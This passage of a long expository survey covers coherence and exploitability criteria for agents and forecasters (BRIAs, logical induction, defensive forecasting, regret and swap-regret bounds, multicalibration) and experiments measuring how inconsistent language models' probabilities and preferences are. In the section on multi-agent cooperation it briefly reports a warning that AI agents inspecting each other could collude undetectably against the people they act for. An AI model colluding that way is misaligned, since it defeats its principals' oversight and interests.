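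The offer that pays only if refused shows why this can be a problem. An agent that always takes the sure option earns 0.5 a round, but the rule "always take the other option" appears to earn 1, so the agent's regret is 0.5 a round. If the agent alternates between the options, its reward halves to 0.25 a round, but each fixed rule now appears to earn only 0.5, so its regret also falls to 0.25. No agent can get lower regret in this problem without using random numbers.

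Standard methods avoid this result by choosing at random and assuming that the environment cannot predict the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in this way, but they object to a theory of rational choice that depends on it. They also show that low regret can be the wrong goal even when the assumption holds. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the environment knows p, the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A:

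| Probability of taking A | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Always taking B gives the agent the lowest regret but also the lowest reward. A BRIA that does not randomise gets 0.75 when it takes A and 0.25 when it takes B, so it learns to take A.

Some philosophers would defend the agent that takes B, because B yields a higher reward for any fixed p above zero. The BRIA also succeeds only if the predictor can foresee its tests. If the predictor knew only that the agent usually takes A, a rare test of B would yield 1. A hypothesis that recommended B and promised 1 would build up a perfect record, and the agent would have to switch to B. Once the predictor noticed, B would yield only 0.25. Garrabrant's exploring agent failed in the same way when it was rewarded for being predicted to take the five.

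Regret also has a practical advantage, which is that its guarantees often come with explicit numbers for a given number of rounds.

### Two BRIAs in a game

An agent that plays against another is part of what its opponent tries to predict. This is one reason Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory without rewards for untaken actions. They prove a folk theorem for two BRIAs that play the same game in every round.

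In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Either player can therefore guarantee itself at least 0.2 by defecting. By the theorem, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than 0.2 on average, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, each BRIA averages at least 0.2 in the limit, as long as its list of hypotheses includes the simplest ones.

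The players can therefore learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle on a pattern in which one always cooperates and the other defects 40% of the time. The defector then averages 0.76 and the cooperator 0.36.

The proof relies on the agent's freedom to choose when to test. Suppose both players mostly cooperate but estimate only 0.3, which is allowed because the criterion forbids only overestimation. Each player must then test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9, but does so only in special rounds in which the opponent also defects. Each test therefore yields 0.2 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.7. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.55, less than the player usually gets for cooperating, fails its tests because the opponent defects in those rounds too.

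The theorem shows only that such agents exist, and two ordinary auctions may not behave this way. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate. Whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins one auction, its copy wins the other, and both players get 0.2. But if the hypotheses can make the two players' choices less alike, for example by using information that only one player sees, defecting can bring a higher reward and cooperation can break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Results differ between versions of the paper, and some lead to Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Oesterheld was still unsure which outcome to expect without careful tuning.

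In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also obtain cooperation, but with Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent that believes another resembles it treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do, so two identical agents can cooperate. They prove that such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to its beliefs about itself and the others. The most general version relies on reflective oracles, which Filan describes as more powerful than any existing computer, so it applies to idealized agents without the computational limits that BRIAs were designed for.

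Cooperation between agents is not always desirable. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, warns that AI agents that can inspect each other's workings might collude against the people they act for, in ways that people cannot detect. According to the survey, researchers have explored almost none of the possible designs for such agents.

### Plans that last more than one round

A BRIA ignores how its choices affect future rewards. If a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers all rewards for the next thousand rounds, the agent should still take it according to the criterion. The theorem about guaranteed payoffs does not address this problem, because it takes the options in each round as given, even if the agent's own choices have made them worse.

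A designer can treat a whole plan as a single option if the task ends after a fixed number of steps and then starts again. For tasks that never restart, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could bid for the sum of all future rewards, discounted so that later rewards count for less. The auction would pay the winner as these rewards arrived. However, a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would have to bid less, because a bad hypothesis might win the auction halfway through and ruin the plan.

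Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe an auction in which programs bid for the right to make each move, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Suppose a move earns nothing now but makes it possible to earn $1 in the next round. Another program might bid 95 cents to make the next move, and that money would go to the program that made the first one. The first program could therefore afford to bid 90 cents for its move. Earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, used versions of this idea. The paper treats both the BRIA criterion and the result that no efficient trader can beat a logical inductor as precise forms of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that traders cannot consistently beat the market.

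Selling control from one step to the next creates new problems. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day and then pays $15 for heads or $5 for tails. A bidder should be willing to pay up to $10 for it. But if anyone can take control by offering slightly more than the original price, a rival can wait for the toss and buy only after heads. The first bidder then gets about $10 for heads and $5 for tails, or $7.50 on average, and will no longer bid $10. Several informed rivals would push the price after heads towards $15, but a single rival has no reason to pay that much. If the rules instead let the owner refuse to sell, a rich bidder can buy control over long periods and keep better bidders out.

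### Choices without coherent prices

Any problem about beliefs can be turned into a problem about choices. For example, an agent could choose a ticket's price each day from a list of whole-cent prices and receive a reward that depends on how accurate that price turns out to be. One might therefore expect a criterion for choices to include the logical induction criterion.

It does not, because of the way a BRIA explores. A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny amount of money, which barely changes the prices, and watching whether it makes a profit. A BRIA can only test a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of advice to exercise more, which people cannot evaluate if they ignore it. Even in a simple problem about the price of a coin toss, a BRIA would choose every possible price infinitely often, although the share of rounds in which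 it chose a wrong one would shrink to zero.

The logical induction criterion rules out an endless series of such exceptions, even if they become ever rarer. The agent's average loss may shrink to zero, but if a trader gains a fixed amount from each exception at no risk, its total gain grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the coherence properties of logical inductors. Conversely, they conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that explores pseudorandomly. They also ask whether the theory can help build better practical systems.

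## Guarantees with explicit numbers, against a named class of tests

Neither the logical induction criterion nor the BRIA criterion sets a deadline, partly because each has to cover an endless list of rival methods. Other guarantees cover only a limited class of tests, named in advance, and can therefore put an explicit bound on how much a forecaster or learner loses within a given number of rounds.

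### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) treats prediction as a game with three players. In each round, a forecaster gives a probability for an event, a gambler named Skeptic bets at those odds, and Reality decides whether the event happens. Skeptic starts with $1 and may never go into debt. If Skeptic's money grows a hundredfold, the forecasts count as bad. Jean Ville proved that this test is very general. For any set of outcomes whose combined probability is below 1% according to the forecaster, Skeptic has a betting strategy that turns the $1 into more than $100 if one of those outcomes occurs.

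The forecaster can keep Skeptic from ever making money, whatever Reality does, if Skeptic's betting rule for each round is continuous and known in advance. As MarketMaker does for a single sentence, the forecaster names a price at which Skeptic would not bet or, if no such price exists, a price of 0 or 1 at which Skeptic's bet cannot win.

Continuity matters for the same reason as in logical induction. Philip Dawid described a case where the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, much like the sentence that refers to its own price. Defensive forecasts approach 0.5 here, and no continuous test can detect the error. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that a forecaster who may randomise can also defeat discontinuous gamblers, and that mixing two forecasts is enough for a yes-or-no event.

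Logical induction makes two main additions to this method. First, LIA has to value bets in all plausible worlds and limit each trader's losses, because it prices many related sentences at once and some of them may never be settled. In the 2005 game, Reality settles each event before the next round. Second, LIA uses TradingFirm to combine all efficient traders, whereas the forecaster in the 2005 game faces one known gambler.

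A forecaster can pass an easy test with bad forecasts. Suppose Skeptic only checks whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* shows that the defensive strategy is then to predict whatever happened the day before. After 10,000 days, the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 0.0001, but if wet and dry days alternate, almost every forecast is completely wrong.

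A harder test checks calibration, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%. Vovk and colleagues ran a forecaster built for this test on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a simple rule that predicts the frequency of ones so far. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas the simple rule would still predict about 25% after all 1,000 zeros.

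### Competing with N rules

Suppose that in each round a learner follows one of N rules, that each rule loses between 0 and 1 point, and that the learner then sees how every rule did. With the exponential weights method, the learner chooses a rule at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−η · the rule's total loss so far),

where η is a small number that sets how fast the learner reacts.

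To bound the regret, let W be the sum of these weights, which starts at N. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, one can show that ln W falls by at least ηℓ − η²/8. After T rounds, ln W is therefore at most ln N − ηL + η²T/8, where L is the learner's total expected loss. But W is at least as large as the weight of the best rule alone, so ln W is at least −η times that rule's loss. Putting the two together gives

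L − (loss of the best rule) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 186 points, or 0.019 a round. If the best rule loses 3,000 points, the learner's expected loss is at most 3,186. The bound holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the method but cannot predict the random choices. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) derives a looser bound, which gives 0.053 a round for the same numbers. Increasing the number of rules to a million raises the 186-point bound only to 263.

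The average regret shrinks over time, but the bound on total regret keeps growing, and for 1,000 rules it reaches about 1,858 after a million rounds. A logical inductor limits each trader's total gain forever. Forecasters can get a similar limit if they score each forecast by its squared error. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* proves that, with N rules, the forecaster's total score is then at most (ln N)/2 worse than the best rule's, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 rules, that is about 3.5.

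Both bounds only compare the learner with the rules on the list. If all 1,000 rules are wrong half the time, the learner may be too. If one rule is always right on even days and another on odd days, the bounds don't require the learner to combine them unless the designer adds a rule that does. But an engineer with a record of how every rule did over 10,000 rounds can calculate the learner's regret and check it against the bound of 186, whereas no finite record can show whether a system meets the logical induction criterion.

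### Predictions that no listed test can refute

A program can score well overall and still predict badly for a particular group. Suppose a program predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. It is multicalibrated if its forecasts are calibrated within every group on a stated list. For example, if women over 60 are on the list, about 70% of those who receive a forecast of 70% survive.

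Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a more general standard. Imagine one set of patients with their real outcomes and another with outcomes drawn at random using the program's own probabilities. The program is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of tests and an error ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A accepts a real case] − Pr[A accepts a simulated case]| ≤ ε.

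If the tests can see each patient's forecast, this standard and multicalibration are essentially equivalent, because each can enforce the other.

The choice of ε matters most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients and 30% of its members survive, but the program predicts 20%. A test that accepts any surviving member of the group accepts 3% of real cases and 2% of simulated ones. The program passes this test at ε = 0.01, even though its forecasts for the group are off by ten percentage points.

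The standard also allows for limited computing power. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, half the individuals are certain to have a good outcome and half a bad one, but no efficient test can tell the two halves apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test, just as efficient traders can't exploit a price of 10 cents when nobody can predict the digits of π. Dwork and colleagues accept the uncomfortable implication that a model can be wrong about every individual without any efficient test detecting it.

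A simple procedure produces such a program. It starts with a forecast of 50% for everyone and looks for a test whose gap exceeds ε. If it finds one, it changes the forecast by ε for each patient whose outcome affects the test's result, in the direction that narrows the gap. Each correction reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least ε². That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the procedure stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 when ε is 0.1 and 2,500 when ε is 0.01.

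The program has to include the tests it used for its corrections, so its size grows in proportion to 1/ε² times the size of a test. The program is much larger if a test may also query it about other patients. With q queries per test, the construction gives a program whose size grows roughly as q to the power of 1/ε². For ten queries and an error of 0.1, this is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants. Under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, no construction can avoid this kind of growth. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, can run much stronger tests if they can query the program than if they only see its past predictions.

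*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration to within an error of ε in general needs about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At an error of 0.01, this is roughly a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds match up to such factors, so a better algorithm could not need many fewer examples.

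Defensive forecasting gives a related guarantee for cases that arrive one at a time, without assuming that they come from a stable population. If each case belongs to at most four groups, then after T cases the sum of the forecasts in any group differs from the sum of the outcomes by at most 2√T, which is 200 when T is 10,000. The average forecast is therefore within 0.04 of the average outcome in a group with 5,000 cases, but the bound is 0.5 in a group with 400, which is almost no protection.

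### What an opponent can extract from a learner

Low regret does not protect a learner from an opponent who plans ahead. Hartline illustrates this with a game between a leader and a learner. The table sets one small payoff to 0.1 and lists the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
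| Leader plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader had to announce a fixed strategy, possibly a randomized one, and the learner chose its best reply, the leader could earn at most 0 per round. Economists call this maximum the leader's Stackelberg value.

Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far, which is roughly what exponential weights does. The leader plays Up for 5,000 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. The leader then switches to Down. Left still has the best record for another 500 rounds, and then the learner switches to Right for the remaining 4,500. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 9,000 in all. The learner earns nothing overall, but its regret is zero because no single action would have earned more over the 10,000 rounds.

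Swap regret detects this mistake. It measures how much more the learner could have earned by choosing a replacement for each action and using it whenever it played that action:

swap regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules f, of Σₜ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)],

where aₜ is the learner's action in round t and uₜ gives the payoff of each action in that round. In the 4,500 rounds when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time, so its swap regret is 4,500.

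A 2007 method by Blum and Mansour keeps swap regret low by running a separate learner for each of the k actions. It mixes their recommendations so that each learner's weight equals the probability of playing the action assigned to it. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline bounds the swap regret per round by 2√(k ln k / T) over T rounds, which is about 0.096 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds.

If the learner's swap regret averages r per round, the leader earns on average at most its Stackelberg value plus C·r per round, where C depends on the game. When swap regret is low, each action the learner uses is close to the best reply to the leader's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner plays that action. The leader therefore does little better in those rounds than if it had announced that behaviour in advance.

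But C can be large. Suppose the leader gains 1 whenever the learner passes up a reward of 0.01. A swap regret of 0.005 a round then allows the leader to gain 0.5 a round. The size of C depends partly on the units used for the learner's payoffs. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) points out that swap regret scales with those payoffs, but the amount a leader can extract does not. It therefore proposes measuring the distance between the patterns of play a leader can induce and those possible against a learner with no swap regret.

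The same paper proves that if a learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to time, some opponent exists against whom it would have done strictly better with any no-swap-regret method. The guarantee also covers only one learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (November 2026) describes a game in which two learners each try to match a leader's move, while the leader wants the two learners to differ. Even if both learners use Blum and Mansour's method, the leader can manipulate them jointly. For games with hidden information or several moves, Hartline notes that protection requires stronger conditions than low swap regret.

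Regulators could still use the measure. Hartline proposes counting a seller's pricing algorithm as competitive if its swap regret vanishes over time. A regulator can estimate swap regret from sales records if the algorithm has tried enough different prices and has recorded how likely it was to choose each one.

### Late or missing feedback

The regret bounds above assume that the learner soon finds out how every option would have performed. If it sees only the reward of the option it chose, it must explore, and it corrects for rarely chosen options by dividing each reward by the probability of choosing that option. The best bound Hartline cites for this case is 2.63√(N ln N / T) per round. For 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2.2, which is useless because the learner cannot lose more than 1 per round. The bound falls to 0.019 only after about 138 million rounds.

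Delayed answers also weaken the bound. If each answer arrives within 100 rounds, a designer can run 100 separate learners in rotation, so that each one gets its answer before its next turn. Their combined regret bound is ten times as large, about 1,858 over 10,000 rounds. For an open conjecture in mathematics, nobody can state a maximum delay, so this method gives no bound, though a logical inductor can still assign such conjectures probabilities.

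### Prices for logically related claims

A forecaster can have low regret on every question and still give "A and B" a higher probability than A. Prediction markets that sell tickets on combinations of events face the same problem. Many use an automated market maker, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, that always quotes a price. It sets the price of each complete combination of answers in proportion to exp(q/b), where q is the number of tickets sold on that combination and b is a constant. Exponential weights uses the same formula, with past performance in place of tickets sold.

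With N combinations and equal starting prices, the market maker can lose at most b·ln N. A market on 100 yes-or-no claims has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, but if b is $100, the market maker can lose at most about $6,931. The prices, however, are hard to compute. Before anyone trades, all combinations cost the same, so the price of a statement is the fraction of combinations that make it true. To quote that price exactly, the market maker has to count the combinations that make the statement true.

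*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proves that exact pricing is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This holds even when traders may place only very restricted kinds of bets. In some of these cases, a computer can match traders' offers in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from having to quote consistent prices at all times.

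Pricing is easier in some special cases. For certain bets on tournaments, the market maker can store its prices in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which events depend directly on which others. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock 2012) works out which bets leave the network's structure unchanged. Other bets require approximations, and *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) also presents approximate pricing as a possible approach when exact pricing is intractable.

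A designer can instead choose which logical relations to enforce. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* notes that its bounds for competing with N rules also hold if the rules can see the forecaster's prediction and revise it. One such rule could lower the price of "A and B" whenever it exceeds the price of A. With a million such rules, the bound for squared error rises only from 3.5 to 6.9. But the forecaster would have to run all of them every round, and they would still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible relations among 100 claims.

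## Measuring how exploitable language models are (2023–2026)

Researchers can measure how exploitable a language model is, even though developers do not build models to meet any of the bounds above. They ask the model for probabilities or choices, look for trades that would take money from it, and turn what they find into a score. The trades are hypothetical, and the "profit" measures only how inconsistent the model's answers are.

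### A guaranteed profit from related forecasts

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke simple rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. They scored each rule differently, so violations of different rules were hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these separate scores with the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

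Doubling every stake at fixed prices doubles the trader's profit, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests only whether a Dutch book exists. Paleka and colleagues instead let prices move as the trader buys, as in Hanson's automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

Suppose a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase of the same question. The trader moves both prices to 55.5%:

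| Answer | Gain on the question | Gain on the paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.232 | +0.327 | +0.095 |
| No | +0.394 | −0.299 | +0.095 |

A higher common price would earn the trader less if the answer is no, and a lower one would earn less if it is yes, so the score is 0.095. For any two forecasts p and q of the same claim, it is

−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

The score is more sensitive when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation are ten percentage points off the correct total of 100%, as are forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation.

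They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program had generated from news articles. They used these to build groups of two to four related questions that tested ten rules, and asked each question separately. The models they tested, all now several generations old, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models. They tested most of the models on 5,000 groups.

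On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule in 58% of cases and the paraphrase rule in 56%. In 27% of cases, it gave a claim a higher probability than one of the claim's consequences. Its average score was 0.06, about the same as the score for the forecasts of 89% and 1%.

Forecasters with lower arbitrage scores also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Its correlation with the overall arbitrage score was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the rule that P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B), the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that broke this rule more on the news questions were, if anything, more accurate.

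Part of the overall correlation reflects general ability. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly less than arbitrage did.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by removing the arbitrage. Their program takes a question, generates related ones, asks the model to forecast them all, and reports the price to which the trader would move the original forecast. It can correct the related forecasts in the same way, up to four levels deep. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program corrected, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

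Whatever the outcome, the corrected forecasts' total score on a logarithmic measure of accuracy beats the originals' by the amount of the trader's profit. This guarantee covers only the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. In the example, if the answer is yes, correcting 70% to 55.5% makes the forecast for the original question less accurate, and all of the gain comes from the paraphrase, which the user never asked about.

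### The best bet against a whole set of forecasts

A test of selected rules can miss contradictions that involve many forecasts at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, search for the best combination of bets against an entire set. They keep prices fixed but limit the trader's stakes to $1 in total. If bᵢ is the stake on event i, pᵢ is the model's probability, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the score is

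the maximum over stakes, subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ).

In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would land in one range, 38.33% that it would land in the next range, and 81.67% that it would land in either. A trader buys a third of a $1 ticket on each of the two ranges and sells a third of a $1 ticket on the combination. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps a third of the 3.34-cent price difference, or about 1.1 cents.

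Andrews and Sarkar prove that this score also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts. In this example, moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction. The score is more meaningful to an engineer than the logarithmic profit, but it treats errors near certainty like any others. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation score 5 cents, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%.

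In one test, researchers showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked for the probabilities of the 14 events formed from one, two or three of those ranges. They asked each question in a new session and covered 100 combinations of stock and date. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting at a model's probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the less exploitable models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

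In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, the score depended heavily on the prompt. Some irrelevant or weakly relevant remarks from the user, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", raised it about tenfold. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% raised it significantly. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced more incoherence. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

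The test does not require the stock's actual return, so it works for returns ten years away. For the same reason, it cannot detect an error that is consistent across all the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The score also depends on the list of events, since adding events can raise it but never lower it.

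A forecaster can also contradict itself over time. Suppose it gives rain a 60% chance today but expects its forecast after the next weather report to average 50%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that a trader can guarantee a profit of at most D/(1 + D) of such a forecaster's initial wealth, where D is the largest gap for any event between the current probability and the expected later one. Here D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9%.

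### Two measures for purchases

Economists test choices with records of what people bought at different prices. Suppose a shopper makes two purchases:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |

Each week, the shopper bought one basket when the other was cheaper. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. They violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which forbids such contradictions in chains of purchases of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it obeys GARP.

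Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. Suppose a trader buys each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sells it to the shopper for $10, its price in the other week. The trader would make $4 on sales of $20, so the index for this pair is 20%. For a longer cycle, the index is the sum of the savings at every step divided by the total spending.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how much waste we must allow for the contradiction to disappear. At an efficiency level of 0.9, a purchase counts as preferred to another basket only if that basket cost no more than 90% of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest level at which no contradiction remains, which is 0.8 here and 1 for a shopper who obeys GARP.

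The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the other basket had cost $9.90 in week 1 and $8 in week 2, Afriat's index would be 0.99, because ignoring a 1% saving is enough to break the cycle. The money pump index would be 10.5%, because it counts the savings in both weeks. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls Afriat's index the most common measure of how close choices come to full rationality, but a high value does not mean that a trader could gain only a little.

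In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reviews the tests on language models. In a 2023 experiment by Yiting Chen and co-authors, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in similar experiments. Andrews cautions that two goods and a small number of budgets leave little room for contradictions. In a later experiment, models complied with GARP much less when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as an economist.

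*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models all did better than random choice, though Llama did worse than people in decisions about risk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

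Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

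P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fitted functions predicted choices better for larger models. The researchers also sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the model's preferences formed a cycle. Random preferences would form one in a quarter of the groups, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

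This is good evidence that the choices have a common structure, but a low rate of cycles does not make a model hard to exploit. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 0.5% would leave roughly 100,000 cycles. A trader needs only one of them if the model would also pay for each swap, which the test did not examine. The prompt also required an answer of "A" or "B", so the test could not detect the gaps in preferences at issue in the dispute over completeness.

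### Changes of wording, order and degree

Earlier questionnaires about models' values gave different results when researchers changed the language, the answer format or the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found also persisted when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, given new option labels or preceded by unrelated text.

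This reply answers the objection for that particular test, but other tests still find a problem. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found contradictions in moral preferences that testing a single phrasing would have missed. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each chose between moral principles in 12 sets of short scenarios. A single ranking could explain the choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model followed its ranking at least nine times out of ten in only 8 of those. No model passed all 12 sets, and whether a model passed a given set depended partly on the order of presentation.

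*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant intransitivity for every combination of model and dataset, after controlling for random variation, option order and labels. Random variation around one fixed ranking therefore does not explain all the cycles.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether fitted preferences carry over to new cases. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues, making 100 ladders of seven steps each. A model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer a better version of the first to the second. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the share of wins ever fell as the outcome improved.

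In direct comparisons between two steps of a ladder, the models chose the better step 97.3% of the time on average. But when the steps were compared with the fixed statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, at 80.1%. Larger models did not always do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

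The test is strict because a sequence fails if it falls even once, say from 50% to 48%. Most sequences rose overall, and an always-rising curve fitted them closely. A small fall doesn't create a money pump by itself. A trader needs a cycle in which the model usually prefers the weaker version to some other statement, that statement to the stronger version, and the stronger version to the weaker one. The results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with model size, but they don't measure how much a trader could extract from a model.

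Other tests compare a model's stated preferences with its other answers or with its actions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, the person should pay $7 to swap the pen for the mug. The answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that good work would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. The models did no better work for the high-ranked outcome. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe a model's later actions much better than stated preferences do.

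### Goldstein's argument that coherence is impossible

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that these failures follow from how language models work. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then outputs the most likely one or picks one at random according to those probabilities. The most likely answer to a question about probability is not necessarily the right probability to bet on.

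Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and the model's uncertainty is spread over three hypotheses about their chances:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

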